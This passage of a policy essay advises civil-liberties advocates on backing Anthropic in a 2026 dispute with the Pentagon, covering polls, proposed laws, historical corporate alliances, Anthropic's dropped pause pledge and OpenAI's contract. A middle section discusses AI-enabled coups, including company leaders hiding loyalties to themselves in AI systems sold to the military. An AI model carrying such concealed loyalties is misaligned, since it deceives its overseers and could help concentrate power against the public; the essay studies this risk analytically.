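Wiblin also appealed to public opinion, asking whether it is democratic to deny people the limits they want. He relied on an Economist/YouGov poll of 1,563 adult citizens that YouGov (2026) conducted on 6–9 March, with a margin of error of 3.4 points. It asked which view came closest to the respondent's own:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| The military may use AI tools "any way it wants" | 25% |
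| Companies may set limits on what the military does with their AI | 44% |
| Not sure | 32% |

Companies lead by a wide margin, but 44 per cent is not a majority, and nearly a third of respondents had no opinion. Democrats favoured the companies by 64 per cent to 10, while Republicans favoured the military by 47 to 24, according to YouGov. The question offered no option for Congress or the courts, so anyone who thought the law should settle the matter had to pick a side or answer "not sure".

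Other polls from the time found similar results. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, published a poll of 1,976 adults interviewed on 25 February. When the question named domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, 53 per cent would let companies restrict their technology, and 29 per cent said companies must give the military full access. *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026), from the campaign group Demand Progress, reported that 53 per cent of voters opposed letting the government compel unrestricted access. The question first gave the military's reason (keeping ahead of China and Russia) and then the companies' reason (weapons that kill without human approval) (Demand Progress, 2026). In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*, which offered a middle answer, 42 per cent said that the company should decide, 23 per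 cent wanted the two sides to compromise, and 17 per cent said that the military should be able to use any important American technology.

These polls are better evidence that the public supports limits than that it wants companies to set them. In a poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, about three quarters of respondents supported limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, far more than the 44 per cent who wanted companies to hold the power. Americans also do not trust the companies much. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reports a July survey with that finding, although the group promoting the result represents smaller technology firms.

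An advocate can fairly say that Americans lean towards limits on military AI and against forcing companies to drop them, but the polls do not show that they want Dario Amodei to set those limits.

### Law in place of contracts

Several civil liberties groups and scholars hold that such questions should not be left to contracts or chief executives. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, praised chief executives who "do the right thing" but wrote in March that Americans cannot rely on them to protect their rights. It said Congress and the courts should set and enforce limits, and it quoted Amodei agreeing: "I actually do believe it is Congress's job."

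Surveillance best shows why a law is necessary. Government agencies can buy location records, browsing histories and financial data from commercial brokers, often without a warrant. EFF gave examples of agencies that already buy such data, including Customs and Border Protection, which has bought advertising data for surveillance. Agencies could not analyse all of this data in the past, but AI makes that possible. According to the Internet Governance Project, a research group, Anthropic asked for contract language that would bar the bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information, and the Pentagon refused. So "all lawful uses" could include building detailed profiles of people who aren't suspected of anything.

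Advocates can ask Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop the government from buying data that it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House passed such a bill in 2024, but the Senate stopped it. Gorski and Toomey, two lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, said Congress should start with this bill. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, also called on Congress to close the data-broker loophole before renewing Section 702, the foreign intelligence surveillance law that also sweeps up Americans' communications.

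*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Just Security, 2026) compares bills on AI weapons that five senators introduced in May and June. Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would prohibit certain uses and require evidence that AI systems for the use of force make no more errors than trained human operators. Adam Schiff's bill would require a clear chain of command. Nearly all the bills require some form of human control, but none fully defines it. An officer who approves hundreds of recommended targets under time pressure might therefore satisfy the wording without exercising much judgement.

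Rozenshtein makes a practical argument for law over contract. The government can buy unrestricted AI from another supplier, so only limits set by legislation would survive a change of supplier or president. In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, David Gantt (2026), a Harvard law student, adds that private limits are brittle and undemocratic. He notes that a new chief executive or board could quietly revise the terms, that Anthropic almost certainly can't monitor some classified uses, and that courts would hesitate to enforce the terms against a president during a war. Gantt accepts that Anthropic may lawfully set its terms, but he objects to a company settling a question of this size for almost 350 million people.

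Gantt claims that private limits make legislation less likely, because a quiet contract clause gives nobody a reason to protest or hold a hearing. He cites the Church Committee, the Senate inquiry whose exposure of spying by the FBI and CIA led to the surveillance law of 1978. The 2026 record supports him in part. The restrictions attracted little public notice in the months after Anthropic signed its Pentagon contract in July 2025. The senators produced their bills after the company refused in public and the department punished it, though the Maduro raid and the war with Iran also drew attention to military AI. The public refusal seems to have helped the case for a law, whereas Gantt expects red lines in general to hurt it. A secret accommodation might have made legislation less likely, as he fears.

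The Internet Governance Project takes the opposing view that companies should have a larger role, with legal protection from retaliation, because developers know their systems better than governments do and notice risks sooner. That is a good argument about reliability, since Anthropic is well placed to say that Claude makes too many mistakes to choose targets. But Anthropic has no special knowledge of how much surveillance a free country should tolerate, so the argument gives it no authority on that question.

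Legislation has its own weaknesses. Michael Klare, who studies arms control, conceded in Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* that the department "will always find a way to get around Congress" if it is determined to. National security laws also often include waivers, and an American law protects mainly Americans. Irion pointed out in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans* that Anthropic's surveillance limit doesn't protect people in the rest of the world. They can't vote for Congress either, so Luckey's democratic argument doesn't apply to them. Advocates outside the United States may reasonably value a company's limits more than American advocates do, if those limits cover them.

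### Support tied to a demand for law

If law should settle the question, an advocate can still help a company in a dispute, but should also demand legislation. The American Civil Liberties Union backed Anthropic in court, and in its announcement Patrick Toomey, one of its lawyers, said that the company had been right to speak out "but Congress also must step up". A general call for Congress to act commits nobody to anything, so the demand should name a bill.

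How advocates word their support also matters. Luckey's objection is fair if they say that Anthropic should decide how the military uses AI. They can avoid it by saying instead that the government may stop buying from Anthropic but may not punish it for refusing. They can also say that the red lines are a stopgap and describe the law that should replace them.

Advocates can also use this demand to test the company. Amodei has said that limiting surveillance is Congress's job, and after the June order Anthropic asked for a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process. Advocates can ask Anthropic to lobby for a specific surveillance bill, including one that would bind its own services. If it wants public limits, it should be willing to spend money and political capital on them. If it declines, it may prefer to keep the decision for itself, and advocates should then support the bill and stop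 supporting the company's claim to set terms.

### If labs can resist, or if states can overrule them

More capable AI could threaten civil liberties and even help someone seize a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone attempting a coup has until now needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI that can do their work removes that check. A head of government could replace staff with systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI company could hide a loyalty to themselves in systems that the military later buys. A few people in a government or an AI company could also keep exclusive access to the most powerful tools for hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design.

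Anthropic's red lines address the danger that a head of government will seize power. Fully autonomous weapons would replace soldiers who might refuse to fire, and mass surveillance could identify the people organising resistance. A company that can refuse to supply such systems makes a coup harder, especially if its competitors refuse too. But the danger of a coup by company leaders calls for more outside control of the company, since outsiders have to be able to inspect its models. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want governments to oversee AI projects more closely and to buy critical systems from several independent providers.

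The risk of hidden loyalties also gives some support to Judge Katsas's concern that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude in training. A military that doesn't know what a model will refuse can't be sure whom the model serves. Anthropic's two limits were in the contract, where the department could read them. An advocate can defend disclosed limits like these, but should oppose any that a company secretly builds into a model, however good its reasons.

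Some people would go further and put the most advanced AI under state control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would take charge of developing superintelligence, and he welcomed it. He trusted a chain of command, courts and a constitution more than an unelected chief executive. This is Luckey's argument on a larger scale, and it gets stronger as AI becomes more powerful. A company with a military advantage over its own government would be intolerable even if its leaders were admirable.

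The courts' performance in 2026 gives Aschenbrenner's argument only limited support. Judge Lin blocked Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, but it took four weeks, even though the dispute was public and the plaintiff was rich. Courts would have much more trouble restraining a classified project that had no independent supplier willing to sue.

Hadshar and colleagues at the research group Forethought examined this kind of centralisation in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), where AGI means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. A single project could end the race among Western companies and might better protect its models from theft, but it could also intensify the race with China. The paper tentatively opposes centralising, mainly because one project would concentrate power with no rival to check it.

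A government can control a company without owning it. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that Washington would more likely use a series of smaller powers than take full ownership. Events since then fit that forecast. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so it had to shut the models down for everyone. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarised Rozenshtein's objection that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for using it.

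The American government can already overrule a lab, so advocates have to decide which of its powers to do so they want to keep. They can support its power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, which lowers the risk of accidents and of misuse by outsiders, while opposing its power to make a company remove safeguards for the government's own use, which raises the risk of a coup. The most dangerous uses would then need the agreement of both the government and a company.

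Under this position, some refusals will be mistaken, and a country at war might suffer for one. Also, if officials can block a company's releases without a legal standard, they can threaten to do so until it drops its restrictions on military use, which turns the power to stop releases into a power to command. This is another reason for Congress to define the danger narrowly and for courts to review each order quickly.

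In this argument, "the state" has usually meant the president and his officials. Cullen O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes dividing the decision between the branches by requiring the executive to get congressional approval before it deploys advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. For AI weapons that could kill with little human intervention, John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict prefers congressional approval to a waiver, which leaves the decision with the president. The elected leaders Luckey refers to would then include the opposition, and they would decide in public. A company's refusal would matter most if the executive went ahead after Congress had said no.

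## Predict whether the company will hold its position

A company's refusal protects the public only while the company keeps refusing. Before advocates defend a firm in court or in the press, they need to predict what it will do when the dispute gets more expensive or when officials offer to end it quietly. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a chief executive is sincere, but they can more easily find out what the firm earns from its position and whether it kept earlier promises.

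### Baptists and bootleggers

The best-known theory of partnerships between campaigners and firms comes from *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle. While reviewing costly proposed regulations for the government in the 1970s, Yandle was surprised to find that some of the industries concerned were afraid he would get rid of the rules. He explained this using the American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to act. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the laws because they profited when their legal competitors were closed.

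Yandle refined the theory in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), observing that firms usually support a rule's details and care little about its principle. A bootlegger wants to stop legal Sunday sales but would never support a ban on Sunday drinking, which a Baptist might. Firms also rely on their moral allies to check that officials enforce the rule. His best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required expensive scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even one that burned clean coal. Eastern producers of dirty coal and most environmental groups were delighted. Electricity customers paid more, and Yandle thought that in some cases the air was no better.

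These partnerships end when the rule's value to the firm changes. Yandle listed new technology, population shifts, changes in input prices, and new information as causes. For example, regulation protected AT&T's telephone monopoly but kept the company out of newer businesses. Once satellites and computers had made those businesses more attractive, the protection was worth less to AT&T. In 1998, Shell left an industry group opposed to the Kyoto climate treaty when it was promoting natural gas as a replacement for coal.

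Yandle was mostly explaining why firms support regulation, whereas Anthropic was resisting an order. The theory still applies, because advocates again supply the moral case and a company again stands to profit. It also suggests what an advocate should write down before making any public statement:

1. What the firm gains from its stance, including sales, recruits, reputation and damage to rivals.
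2. What the stance costs, including lost contracts, legal fees and the hostility of officials.
3. What would reverse that balance, such as a court ruling, a better product, a rival's offer or new owners.
4. What the firm's record shows, especially which promises it kept when they were expensive.

The political setting is part of the third question. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper from George Washington University, found that the moral arguments that succeed vary greatly from one administration to the next. A company that markets itself on a moral argument may drop it when the government changes.

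### Insurers and airbags

In 1977 the US Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit all new cars with airbags or self-fastening seat belts by the 1984 model year. Its road safety agency repealed the requirement in 1981, before it took effect. State Farm, the largest American car insurer, sued together with an insurers' trade association. Safety campaigners publicly attacked the repeal, among them Joan Claybrook, who had run the agency under President Carter. The insurers had a financial interest because they paid injury claims. The agency had estimated that the devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year.

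The Supreme Court ruled for the insurers in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), because the agency had never considered simply requiring airbags. The ruling only returned the question to the agency, whose next rule, in 1984, would have lapsed if states with two thirds of the population passed seat-belt laws. State Farm sued again and lost. In 1989 insurers and safety groups founded a joint lobbying organisation, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, and two years later Congress required airbags.

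The partnership lasted even though early airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes, many of them children. Insurers still wanted fewer injuries, so a research institute they fund helped document the deaths.

### Chemical makers and refrigerants

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are refrigerants that can trap more than a thousand times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency barred several of them from uses such as car air conditioning. Two manufacturers sued, and two others, Honeywell and Chemours, joined the case on the agency's side. Both had invested heavily in patented substitutes. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, also joined on the agency's side.

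The D.C. Circuit struck down much of the rule in August 2017. The agency, by then under President Trump, did not challenge the ruling, and in April 2018 it suspended the whole rule. The two companies and the NRDC asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, but it declined that October. The NRDC and a group of states got the suspension overturned in 2020. That December Congress passed a law to cut the production and use of HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036. Manufacturers and environmental groups had both lobbied for it.

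Honeywell and Chemours wanted older refrigerants, called HFCs, replaced with their own products. Their main substitute is also fluorinated, and several European governments have proposed restricting it along with other PFAS, or "forever chemicals". During the same years, an environmental group sued Chemours over PFAS pollution in a North Carolina river. An advocate who had written down the companies' interest could have predicted that they would remain allies on HFCs and be opponents on PFAS.

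### Apple and encryption

In February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI break into an iPhone. One of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino had used it for work, and the county, which employed him and owned the phone, agreed to the search. Apple refused, and the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other privacy groups filed briefs on its side. Apple sells phones partly on privacy, and it feared that if it built a tool for one police force, others would soon demand it. The FBI dropped the case in March after someone else unlocked the phone, so the case set no precedent.

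Since then, Apple's conduct has depended on what it stood to lose. In 2018 it moved its Chinese customers' cloud data, along with the encryption keys, to a state-backed company in China. Refusing could have shut it out of an enormous market. In 2021 it announced that it would scan photos on users' own devices for images of child abuse. EFF and other former allies campaigned against the plan, and Apple abandoned it.

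In early 2025 the British Home Office secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. Apple kept its promise not to build a way in, but it withdrew its strongest backup encryption from Britain, so its British customers lost that protection. Apple also appealed to a tribunal, where Privacy International and Liberty brought their own challenge. In August the American director of national intelligence said that Britain had dropped the demand, but in October the *Financial Times* reported a new order limited to British users.

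### Sarepta and the muscular dystrophy drug

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. In 2016 Sarepta, a small drug company, asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a treatment called eteplirsen based on a study of 12 boys. The drug raised levels of the protein they lacked, but only to about 1 per cent of normal. At a hearing in April, more than 50 people, many of them parents, spoke for approval. The expert panel narrowly voted against it. Janet Woodcock, who headed the agency's drug centre, overruled her reviewers. In September the agency approved the drug on condition that Sarepta run another trial to confirm that it helped.

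The families wanted a drug that worked, and they had good reason to gamble because they had no alternative. Sarepta needed the approval, which let it charge about $300,000 a year for a typical patient. The agency wanted the results of the further trial by 2021, and Sarepta missed that date by years. European regulators refused the drug in 2018. In November 2025 Sarepta reported that a placebo-controlled trial of two related drugs, approved on the same kind of evidence, had missed its main goal. The company said it would still seek full approval for them. That trial is only indirect evidence about eteplirsen, but nine years after the families' victory, no placebo-controlled trial had shown that this class of drugs slowed the disease.

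### What made the partnerships last

State Farm saved money whenever an airbag prevented an injury. Honeywell and Chemours sold more of their product whenever an old refrigerant left the market. These firms profited from the result the advocates wanted, so they kept working for it after a court defeat, a weak rule and a change of president. Sarepta profited from its drug's approval, whether or not the drug worked. Once it had the approval, the trial that mattered most to patients was an expense and a risk to sales.

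Apple falls between them. It profits when people trust it with private data, so its interests are close to those of privacy groups, but only where customers notice and the government can't shut it out of the market. It was a reliable ally in California, where a public refusal improved its reputation, but a poor one in China.

The insurers and the chemical makers also wanted rules that applied to a whole industry. Under those rules, no carmaker could undercut its competitors by leaving out airbags, and no refrigerant maker could keep selling the old product. A win for Apple or Sarepta applied only to that company, which could later change its mind.

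Four cases with known endings cannot prove a rule, but they suggest asking of any company whether it would still gain from what the advocates want if the government gave up tomorrow. A lasting partnership can still serve a bad cause, as the one over scrubbers did.

### What Anthropic gains and loses

Anthropic mostly does not profit from the limits it defends, since it does not earn more when the government watches fewer people. Like Apple, it gains from being the firm that refused. Nossel reports in *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* that Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store after the break with the Pentagon, with a reported million new users a day. The refusal also helps the company recruit and keep employees drawn by its reputation for safety.

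Jack Poulson, a journalist who left Google over its plans for a censored Chinese search engine, told The American Conservative for *The Big Problem with Anthropic's 'AI Safety' Brand* that the feud may be a marketing strategy aimed at liberals in Silicon Valley, because Anthropic's reputation for ethics is what distinguishes it from OpenAI. The magazine pointed out that Claude works inside Maven, a Palantir system that military planners used to draw up target lists for strikes in Iran. Poulson may be right, and that would make Anthropic easier to predict. A company whose brand depends on two limits has a strong commercial reason to uphold them in public. It has much less reason to resist on matters the public can't see, such as the classified use of its models.

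The designation seems to have cost Anthropic less than the several billion dollars it had feared. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation and described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. On 19 November, with the designation upheld and still in force, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors evidently thought the company could do without the Pentagon's business.

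Anthropic could still give way, and is more likely to do so on autonomous weapons than on surveillance. Amodei defended the weapons limit mainly by arguing that today's models are not reliable enough, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve them. Nossel concluded that it was unclear whether Anthropic found such weapons intolerable or merely premature. If it finds them merely premature, a better model in 12 or 18 months would remove the objection, and the company could drop the limit without contradicting itself. The case against surveillance rests more on civil liberties, a concern that better models would not remove.

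Public shareholders are a new source of pressure, since they may accept the loss of a $200 million contract but object to losing more customers. A settlement is probably the most likely way for Anthropic to retreat. The department could lift the designation in exchange for looser wording, and Anthropic could announce that it had kept its red lines. Advocates should therefore decide in advance what wording would count as giving up.

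Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, made the opposite forecast in May, telling the D.C. Circuit that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", Axios reported. Anthropic's record in the negotiations does not support that, since the company had started with many restrictions and cut them to two. Her worry was more reasonable for future models, because nobody could list their abilities in a contract.

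In March, Nossel doubted that Amodei would hold out permanently if the courts did not help him. By December the company had lost in the D.C. Circuit and still had not accepted the department's terms, which is the best evidence that it intends to keep its limits on surveillance and weapons. An advocate could reasonably predict that the surveillance limit will last for several years and that the weapons limit will narrow as the models improve.

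### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic has also made a large retreat. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, it publicly promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In practice, this meant pausing if its safety work fell behind. A new version without the promise to pause took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum.

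Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose the ability to do safety research. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it has moved security strong enough to stop a state from stealing its models into the second category. One executive told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

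The old promise was weaker than most people thought. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, noted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the promise and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, traced how that exception grew. In the 2023 version, it applied in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was close to causing a global catastrophe. In the second version, it applied if a competitor was merely about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. They found that many people still read the pledge as binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

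Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer it. They thought that Anthropic was unlikely ever to have paused, and that an honest statement of its limits was better than a promise it would break. The company kept its existing protections and agreed to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. But it still largely evaluates itself, and reporting an unacceptable risk will cause less alarm than pausing.

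| | The two red lines | The pledge to pause |
|---|---|---|
| What keeping it put at risk | Government work, and some business customers | The company's place among the leading developers |
| What rivals were doing | Accepting "all lawful" uses | Continuing to train, with no matching pledge |
| Who would notice a retreat | The press, staff and a court, if the contract changed openly | Mainly people who read safety policies |
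| Position in December 2026 | Kept | Dropped |

The argument from competition works equally well against the red lines. If the Pentagon can buy the same service from xAI, Anthropic's refusal just gives the work to a less careful supplier. Anthropic accepted that reasoning for its pledge but rejected it for its contract. The best explanation is that losing the Pentagon cost the company some revenue, whereas a long pause could have ended its role as a leading developer. Advocates should expect it to keep promises that don't threaten that role, and should worry if a future government threatens something it needs to compete, such as chips or permission to release models.

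Anthropic has behaved better since February than a company that had stopped caring would have. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met one goal, building an automated system to find ways around its own safeguards, almost three months early, though the company set the test and judged the result. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No rival had agreed to do the same. But the delay is voluntary, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

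Ortutay reports that Amodei also asked for laws that would block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. These laws would hold every developer to something close to the promise his company had dropped. Yandle would expect a firm to like a rule that binds its competitors, and the rule might also suit a leading developer that could afford to comply. But it would give Anthropic the kind of interest that kept State Farm and Honeywell in their coalitions, because the company could be careful without falling behind.

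### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claimed that the 27 February deal had more safeguards than any earlier classified contract, including Anthropic's. It listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and automated decisions like those in "social credit" systems. The contract itself allowed use for "all lawful purposes".

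The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract prohibits the company's system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. But the department writes that policy, and its current directive permits autonomous weapons after a review by senior officials. OpenAI has responded to this kind of objection by saying that the contract refers to the rules in force when it was signed, so later changes cannot loosen the restrictions. That protects against later changes to the policy but does not close gaps in the current one.

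The agreement quickly drew criticism. Uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by nearly 300 per cent, according to early reports cited by EFF, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the first agreement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The company's lead robotics researcher resigned over the contract, according to Strover's *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics* (2026). On 2 March OpenAI published an amendment under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, including surveillance using personal data bought from commercial brokers. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. The amendment was still unsigned the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns*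 (2026).

The part about purchased data matters because Anthropic had asked for limits on bulk data about Americans and the Pentagon had refused. EFF doubted that the new wording would bind anyone. Intelligence agencies have long said they collect Americans' messages only incidentally, so a ban on "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance may not affect their main practice. The amendment also applies only so far as it is "consistent with applicable laws", which the government has interpreted very much in its own favor.

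OpenAI's stronger protection is technical. It runs the model on its own cloud systems, operates and updates the filters that check each use, and keeps its own cleared engineers involved. It can therefore stop a forbidden use if it is willing to, whereas Anthropic had contractual bans that it could not enforce. OpenAI can also change the model's behaviour during an operation. According to Michael's memorandum, the department had feared that Anthropic might do this.

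The documents that came out later are less clear about what the department wanted from OpenAI. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, obtained a version of the contract that asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicated that OpenAI had accepted that version. OpenAI and the department say that it was a draft and that the final contract does not contain the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that Biddle's version was the executed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Either way, the department asked for such a model, so advocates should find out what OpenAI's filters refuse in practice.

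### Does one refusal change what the government gets?

An earlier refusal, Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018, had little lasting effect. The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, and by 2026 the programme was using Claude. After employee protests, Google had promised not to build AI for weapons, but it deleted that promise in February 2025.

Anthropic's refusal delayed the department, which in June was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on its classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On 31 August ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the platform over which the dispute had begun, giving the department three suppliers there without Anthropic (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). An advocate who backed the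 company hoping to deny the military these uses would have been disappointed.

The refusal did change the terms of OpenAI's contract. Without it, few people outside the government would have read the contract, and OpenAI would have had no reason to rewrite the surveillance clause within three days. The gain is modest and depends on wording a court may never interpret, but it came from public pressure on a second company. Advocates who want to limit what the government gets would therefore do well to put as much effort into the replacement supplier as into the firm that refused.

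### The case for refusing together

Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* called on the leading developers to reject the Pentagon's demand together. It argued that the few companies making the most capable models have leverage only if they act as a group, and that if they undercut one another, every powerful customer will learn that safety limits are negotiable. It added that a company can't check whether a use is "lawful" once its model is inside classified systems, and that suppliers share the blame when harm comes to light, as Facebook did after the violence in Myanmar.

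By the time of its update on 25 February, xAI had reportedly already agreed to supply Grok for classified work without restrictions. This is the usual weakness of a pact among firms to refuse a contract, because each refusal makes the contract more valuable to a firm that accepts. OpenAI took the contract, though it showed some solidarity by telling the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk and asking officials to offer OpenAI's terms to every lab.

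American antitrust law is also an obstacle to labs refusing together. In 1983 lawyers in Washington who defended poor people at the city's expense jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that this was an illegal boycott, even though the lawyers also said that better pay would serve their clients' rights. Labs that refused over surveillance would not be asking for more money, so a court might rule differently, but few company lawyers would want to take that risk. Advocates can avoid the problem by pressing each company separately to refuse, as long as they don't pass assurances between companies.

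A successful joint refusal would also weaken the best defence of Anthropic's conduct, which was that the Pentagon could buy from someone else. If every capable supplier refused the same use, a handful of executives would be deciding whether the Pentagon could use the technology that way, and Luckey's objection would apply in full. Advocates might accept that when an order is plainly illegal, but a joint refusal would be hard to defend if Congress had approved the policy.

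Antitrust law generally allows competitors to ask Congress for a law together, and the decision then rests with elected officials. Congress eventually passed laws on both airbags and refrigerants, so no company could undercut its competitors by ignoring the standard. OpenAI, Anthropic and several others say that they share a limit on mass domestic surveillance, and OpenAI's amended contract already covers data bought from brokers. Advocates can ask the companies to endorse a bill that puts the same restriction into law but omits the word "intentionally". A refusal would be useful evidence about whether a company's red line is likely to last.

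## Count what the alliance costs in independence

Helping a company could be a mistake even if an advocate decides that the government acted unlawfully, that the company's limits deserve support, and that the company will probably keep them. The same company will eventually do something the advocate wants to stop. By then, officials and journalists may see the advocate as the company's friend, and the advocate may have become one without noticing. When a body meant to serve the public comes to serve the firms it deals with, social scientists call it capture. They have mostly studied it in government agencies, but advocacy groups have many of the same weaknesses.

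### Why a few firms beat millions of citizens

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, published the classic account in 1971. Many economists then assumed that governments regulate to protect the public when markets fail. Stigler treated regulation as a product that industries acquire from politicians. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, explain his reasoning, which runs roughly like this:

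1. Only the state can legally force people to pay or obey, so its power is valuable to any firm that can direct it.
2. Firms can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, handicap substitutes for their products or hold prices up.
3. Each of these favours brings a few firms a lot of money and costs each citizen very little.
4. Firms therefore have good reason to organise, while citizens have little reason even to find out what is happening.
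5. Politicians need campaign money, help with getting out the vote and jobs for their supporters, and firms can supply them.
6. Politicians therefore tend to shape regulation to suit the firms.

Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers one dollar a year and brings five firms $20 million each. No customer will spend a day fighting over a dollar, but each firm can afford a team of lobbyists.

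Stigler found a strong tendency with exceptions, and his evidence for it was thin. He showed that American states limited truck sizes more strictly where trucks competed most with railways, and he took this as a sign of the railways' influence. But the states with looser limits may have had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger. Within a few years Congress also deregulated airlines and trucking, and passed environmental and consumer laws that industry opposed. Stigler himself allowed that an industry may have regulation "thrust upon it", in a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018).

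Advocacy groups exist partly to correct this tendency by doing work that no single citizen has a reason to do. Few citizens will pay for that work, for the same reason. A group that speaks for millions may therefore depend on grants from a few rich donors, and a growing share of the people willing to fund AI safety got rich from AI.

### Capture without a bribe

To explain why American bank regulators so often sided with the banks before the 2008 financial crisis, law professor James Kwak argued in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) that officials also adopt an industry's views for reasons other than money or evidence. They tend to agree with people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. Kwak describes a visit that staff from the new consumer finance bureau paid to a large bank in 2010. An employee of the bank's regulator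 told a bank executive, "No, I'm one of you," when the executive mistook the employee for one of the visitors and introduced himself.

Experiments support each part of this account. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random. In another experiment, people offered more money to partners whom the experimenters had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz. But these experiments do not prove that friendship or status decided any particular banking rule. Regulators always have several reasons for what they believe, and Kwak (2016) conceded in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that data on their social ties to lobbyists is hard to find.

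AI safety has the kind of social ties that Kwak described. Many people in the field come from effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where each dollar does the most good. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported in March 2026 that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for one of the movement's conferences, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, co-founded the grantmaker that became the field's largest funder, and he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. These ties don't show that any advocate has gone easy on Anthropic. But a campaigner who shares friends and a movement with Anthropic's staff will probably find their explanations more convincing than a Pentagon official's,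 and fighting the same opponent in public will strengthen that tendency.

Advocates can also lose their independence by sharing decisions. The sociologist Philip Selznick called this co-optation in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency created in 1933 to develop a poor region with dams and cheap electricity. To win local support, the agency ran its farm programme through the region's agricultural colleges and their allies. The colleges protected the agency politically, but they mostly served better-off farmers. The agency ended up taking the colleges' side against other federal programmes and changing its own policy on public land.

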